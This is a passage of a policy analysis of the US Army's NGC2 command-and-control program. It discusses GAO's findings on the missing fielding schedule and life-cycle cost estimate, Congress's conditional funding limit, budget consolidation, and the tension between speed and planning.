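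The 11th Airborne Division isn't on GAO's list for 2027, which is another reason to doubt that all of I Corps will have the full stack by September 2027. Anduril's contract ends about a year before the 2032 goal. The last divisions may have the data layer by then, even without new radios, but the Army may need another contract to support it.

### What GAO examined

GAO's auditors worked on their report from January 2025 to August 2026. They read the Army's requirements, test results, contract information and budget documents, and interviewed officials, but did not test NGC2 themselves. They compared how the Army manages the program with how leading companies decide whether to keep investing in a product.

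GAO says those companies keep revising a business case that covers what users need, what the product will do, when it will be ready, and what it will cost and be worth. GAO found that the Army did well on the first two but poorly on schedule, cost and value.

The Army changed its requirements after tests, revising NGC2's main requirements document twice after May 2024 to add more resilience and AI support for decisions. It also planned to keep surveying the market for newer technology, and it used purchasing methods that let it add suppliers. GAO credits these practices because if the Army fixed every detail in advance, it could spend years building something soldiers no longer wanted.

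The Army had no schedule beyond fiscal 2027 showing which units would receive NGC2 in which year, and no estimate of the whole effort's lifetime cost. GAO concluded that the Army therefore couldn't tell whether it had enough time and money to meet its 2032 goal.

GAO recommended that the Army produce a schedule naming the units for each fiscal year and submit a preliminary estimate of the program's lifetime cost with the fiscal 2028 budget request. GAO said the estimate could be a range and that the Army should keep revising both the schedule and the estimate. The Pentagon agreed with both recommendations and described steps it was taking.

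Army officials had told GAO they wanted to finish the software planning phase before estimating the cost, so that the estimate could draw on the two prototypes. That was a good reason to wait in 2025, but a weaker one after the prototype phase ended in July 2026. The Army expected to complete a cost estimate for the software programs before the end of September 2026, but does not appear to have published one. That estimate would still leave out much of the program, because the transport layer, which the Army buys mostly by other methods, made up more than half of the 2026 request.

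The Army also doesn't expect to have standard equipment lists for the transport and infrastructure layers until about October 2027. The fiscal 2028 budget request should come out months earlier, so the cost estimators will have to work without a settled list of what each division gets. At first, the Army can therefore honestly give only a cost range.

### What a lifetime estimate contains

A life-cycle cost estimate covers the cost of developing, buying, running and disposing of a system. Running costs are easy to underestimate. In a separate review of weapon systems, GAO listed them as repair parts, maintenance, contract services and personnel. Of 36 systems whose support the Pentagon had reviewed, 14 had "critical" cost growth, meaning their expected costs had risen at least 25% since the latest independent estimate or at least 50% since the original one.

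The only firm starting point for estimating NGC2's cost is the 4th Division. Officials told GAO that its full stack cost over $1 billion, including hardware, software and licenses. They also expect an armored division to cost more than an airborne one. At $1 billion each, 11 divisions would cost $11 billion, but this leaves out the corps headquarters and everything the Army pays after delivery. The table shows how much those later costs could matter over ten years, though all its assumptions except the $1 billion are invented.

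| Assumption | Low case | High case |
|---|---|---|
| Buying the full stack for one division | $1 billion | $1.3 billion |
| Support and licenses each year | 8% of the purchase price | 15% of the purchase price |
| Replacing worn or outdated equipment over ten years | 25% of the purchase price | 75% of the purchase price |
| Ten-year total for 11 divisions | About $23 billion | About $46 billion |

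The purchase accounts for less than half of the total even in the low case. If the real figures were close to these, the Army could afford to equip every division but not to keep all the equipment running.

Such an estimate is harder to make for NGC2 than for a truck, whose final design lets an estimator price its parts and look up how often similar trucks break down. NGC2's software constantly changes and has no final version, so nobody knows which applications it will use in 2031 or how much their makers will charge. A new AI application might also require more powerful computers in every command post.

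The Army can still estimate the cost without predicting each application. It can price a team of engineers of a given size, a yearly license for each user, and new computers every few years, then show how the total changes if licenses cost twice as much or computers last half as long. The estimate will be wrong in its details, but Congress would know whether the Army is asking for something like $20 billion or $50 billion.

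The most useful figure for the Anduril contract would be the yearly price of the data layer once every division has it. Without that figure, the Army can't easily tell whether a later option is good value.

### Congress's condition on half the money

In August 2025, Representative Andrew Garbarino proposed limiting the Army to half of its fiscal 2026 money for NGC2 until it sent Congress a report. His *Amendment to Rules Committee Print 119-8* (Garbarino, 2025) asked for detailed funding plans and an assessment of what current and proposed equipment cost and could do. It also asked for testing and fielding plans, including how new equipment would resist disruption and use encryption certified by the National Security Agency. Finally, the Army would have to explain how new systems would work with its existing ones and with those of foreign partners.

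The limit survived negotiations between the House and Senate, according to Defense Daily's *Lawmakers Seek To Fence Off Half Of NGC2 Funding*, and became law on 18 December 2025. Unlike Garbarino's version, the enacted text in LegisLetter's *S. 1071* (2025) also requires the Army to describe its plans to complete developmental tests and a formal operational test before it fields new capabilities for anything other than experiments.

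The law held back about $1.65 billion, by GAO's count of the request, until the Army submitted a report containing plans. This condition was fairly weak, because the Army didn't have to show that NGC2 worked and lawmakers didn't have to approve the report before the Army could spend the money.

Neither the Army nor the congressional committees appear to have announced whether the Army submitted the report. The September contract doesn't show whether it did, because the base period is small enough for the Army to have paid for it from the half it was free to use. GAO's August report doesn't discuss the condition either. A member of Congress could find out by letter, and the answer would matter because the Army's report should contain some of the planning that GAO found missing.

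The item on testing raises a harder question because the Army doesn't appear to have announced a formal operational test of NGC2, even though the equipment that III Armored Corps is receiving and the software planned for I Corps are for regular use. The Army's evaluators assessed PC-C6, but the Army called that event an experiment. It may have counted PC-C6 as an operational test, or decided that equipment already in use elsewhere wasn't a new capability. Either way, the Army should be able to show lawmakers the plan it gave them and explain where these deliveries fit.

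The House committee's bill for 2027, as republished in Bill Sponsor's *National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), has no section on NGC2 among its procurement provisions, where the same limit would normally appear. The Senate committee's version, in Bill Sponsor's *An original bill to authorize appropriations for fiscal year 2027* (2026), has none there either. But Section 802 of the Senate bill would limit some funds until Congress receives a report on how the Pentagon uses the software acquisition pathway, the purchasing rules that cover much of NGC2.

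The committees may have dropped the limit because the Army satisfied them. But they approved their bills in June, before PC-C6 and two months before GAO published its findings, so they couldn't have been responding to either. The Senate still hadn't passed its version in mid-October, so lawmakers had time to add GAO's two recommendations as requirements, which the Army would find harder to put off.

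### What lawmakers can see

The Army is also changing how it presents the program's budget. It merged 12 major command and control budget lines into six for fiscal 2027, according to Breaking Defense's *Army C2 to see more budget line consolidation in FY27* (2026). The article cites Under Secretary Mike Obadal's argument that merged lines let managers move money from "stagnant or obsolete efforts" to better ones.

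He has a good case. Suppose the Army finds that its antennas overheat and wants to spend less on them and more on servers. It could do so at once if the budget had a few broad lines, but with many narrow ones it might have to ask Congress for permission and wait months. Broad lines would also make it harder for lawmakers to notice if managers moved money from radios to cover a software overrun. The Army could keep the flexibility and report to Congress every three months on what it had moved and why.

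Congress can also learn from companies that lose work. They are biased, but they know the technology and can suggest questions that lawmakers' staff wouldn't think of. In Breaking Defense's *Army official to industry*, Obadal warned companies unhappy with NGC2 that taking their complaints to lawmakers would be a "non-starter" with the Army, and told them to "avoid being negative about competitors or current solutions". Program officials naturally tire of lobbying by disappointed bidders, but a company that depends on Army contracts is likely to hear a threat and may keep quiet about real faults as well as invented ones. Obadal had also objected to Chiulli's security memo, so Congress has reason to ask for written evidence rather than rely on what people volunteer.

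### Speed against planning

The Army argues that moving slowly is dangerous too. If it spent three more years perfecting its plans, soldiers might have to fight with the old equipment, and the technology in the plans would be out of date.

GAO's 2026 assessment of weapon programs supports part of this. GAO found that major programs took over 12 years on average to deliver a capability. But it also found that some programs on a faster purchasing path were delayed because they had started with technology that wasn't ready.

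Following the two recommendations would hardly slow NGC2 down, because a few analysts could draft a list of units and a cost range while Anduril installs software in I Corps. The Pentagon's November 2025 acquisition strategy makes speed the main principle for buying weapons, but GAO points out that it also calls for early and accurate cost estimates. The Army's reluctance may have more to do with the consequences of publishing the numbers. A published schedule would make delays obvious, and a total of $30 billion or $40 billion would draw more attention from budget cutters than $3.8 billion a year does.

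Early estimates can also do harm if people treat them as promises. If the Army had committed in 2025 to an exact list of radios, it might have kept buying them after they overheated at Fort Irwin. GAO's answer is to revise the estimate regularly, which would work only if Congress accepted that the numbers would change and asked why when they did.

The greater danger of having no plan is that the Army will stop halfway. If Congress funds the 2027 request, the Army will have money for six of its 11 divisions before it has to show anyone a lifetime cost. If support for those six then cost twice as much as expected, the Army might have to delay the other five. It would be paying for both NGC2 and the old systems, and the five divisions still waiting would have to retype data to share it with the other six. Given how poor the old systems are, buying for six divisions on incomplete information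 is a reasonable risk, but Congress shouldn't pay for the remaining five on the same basis.
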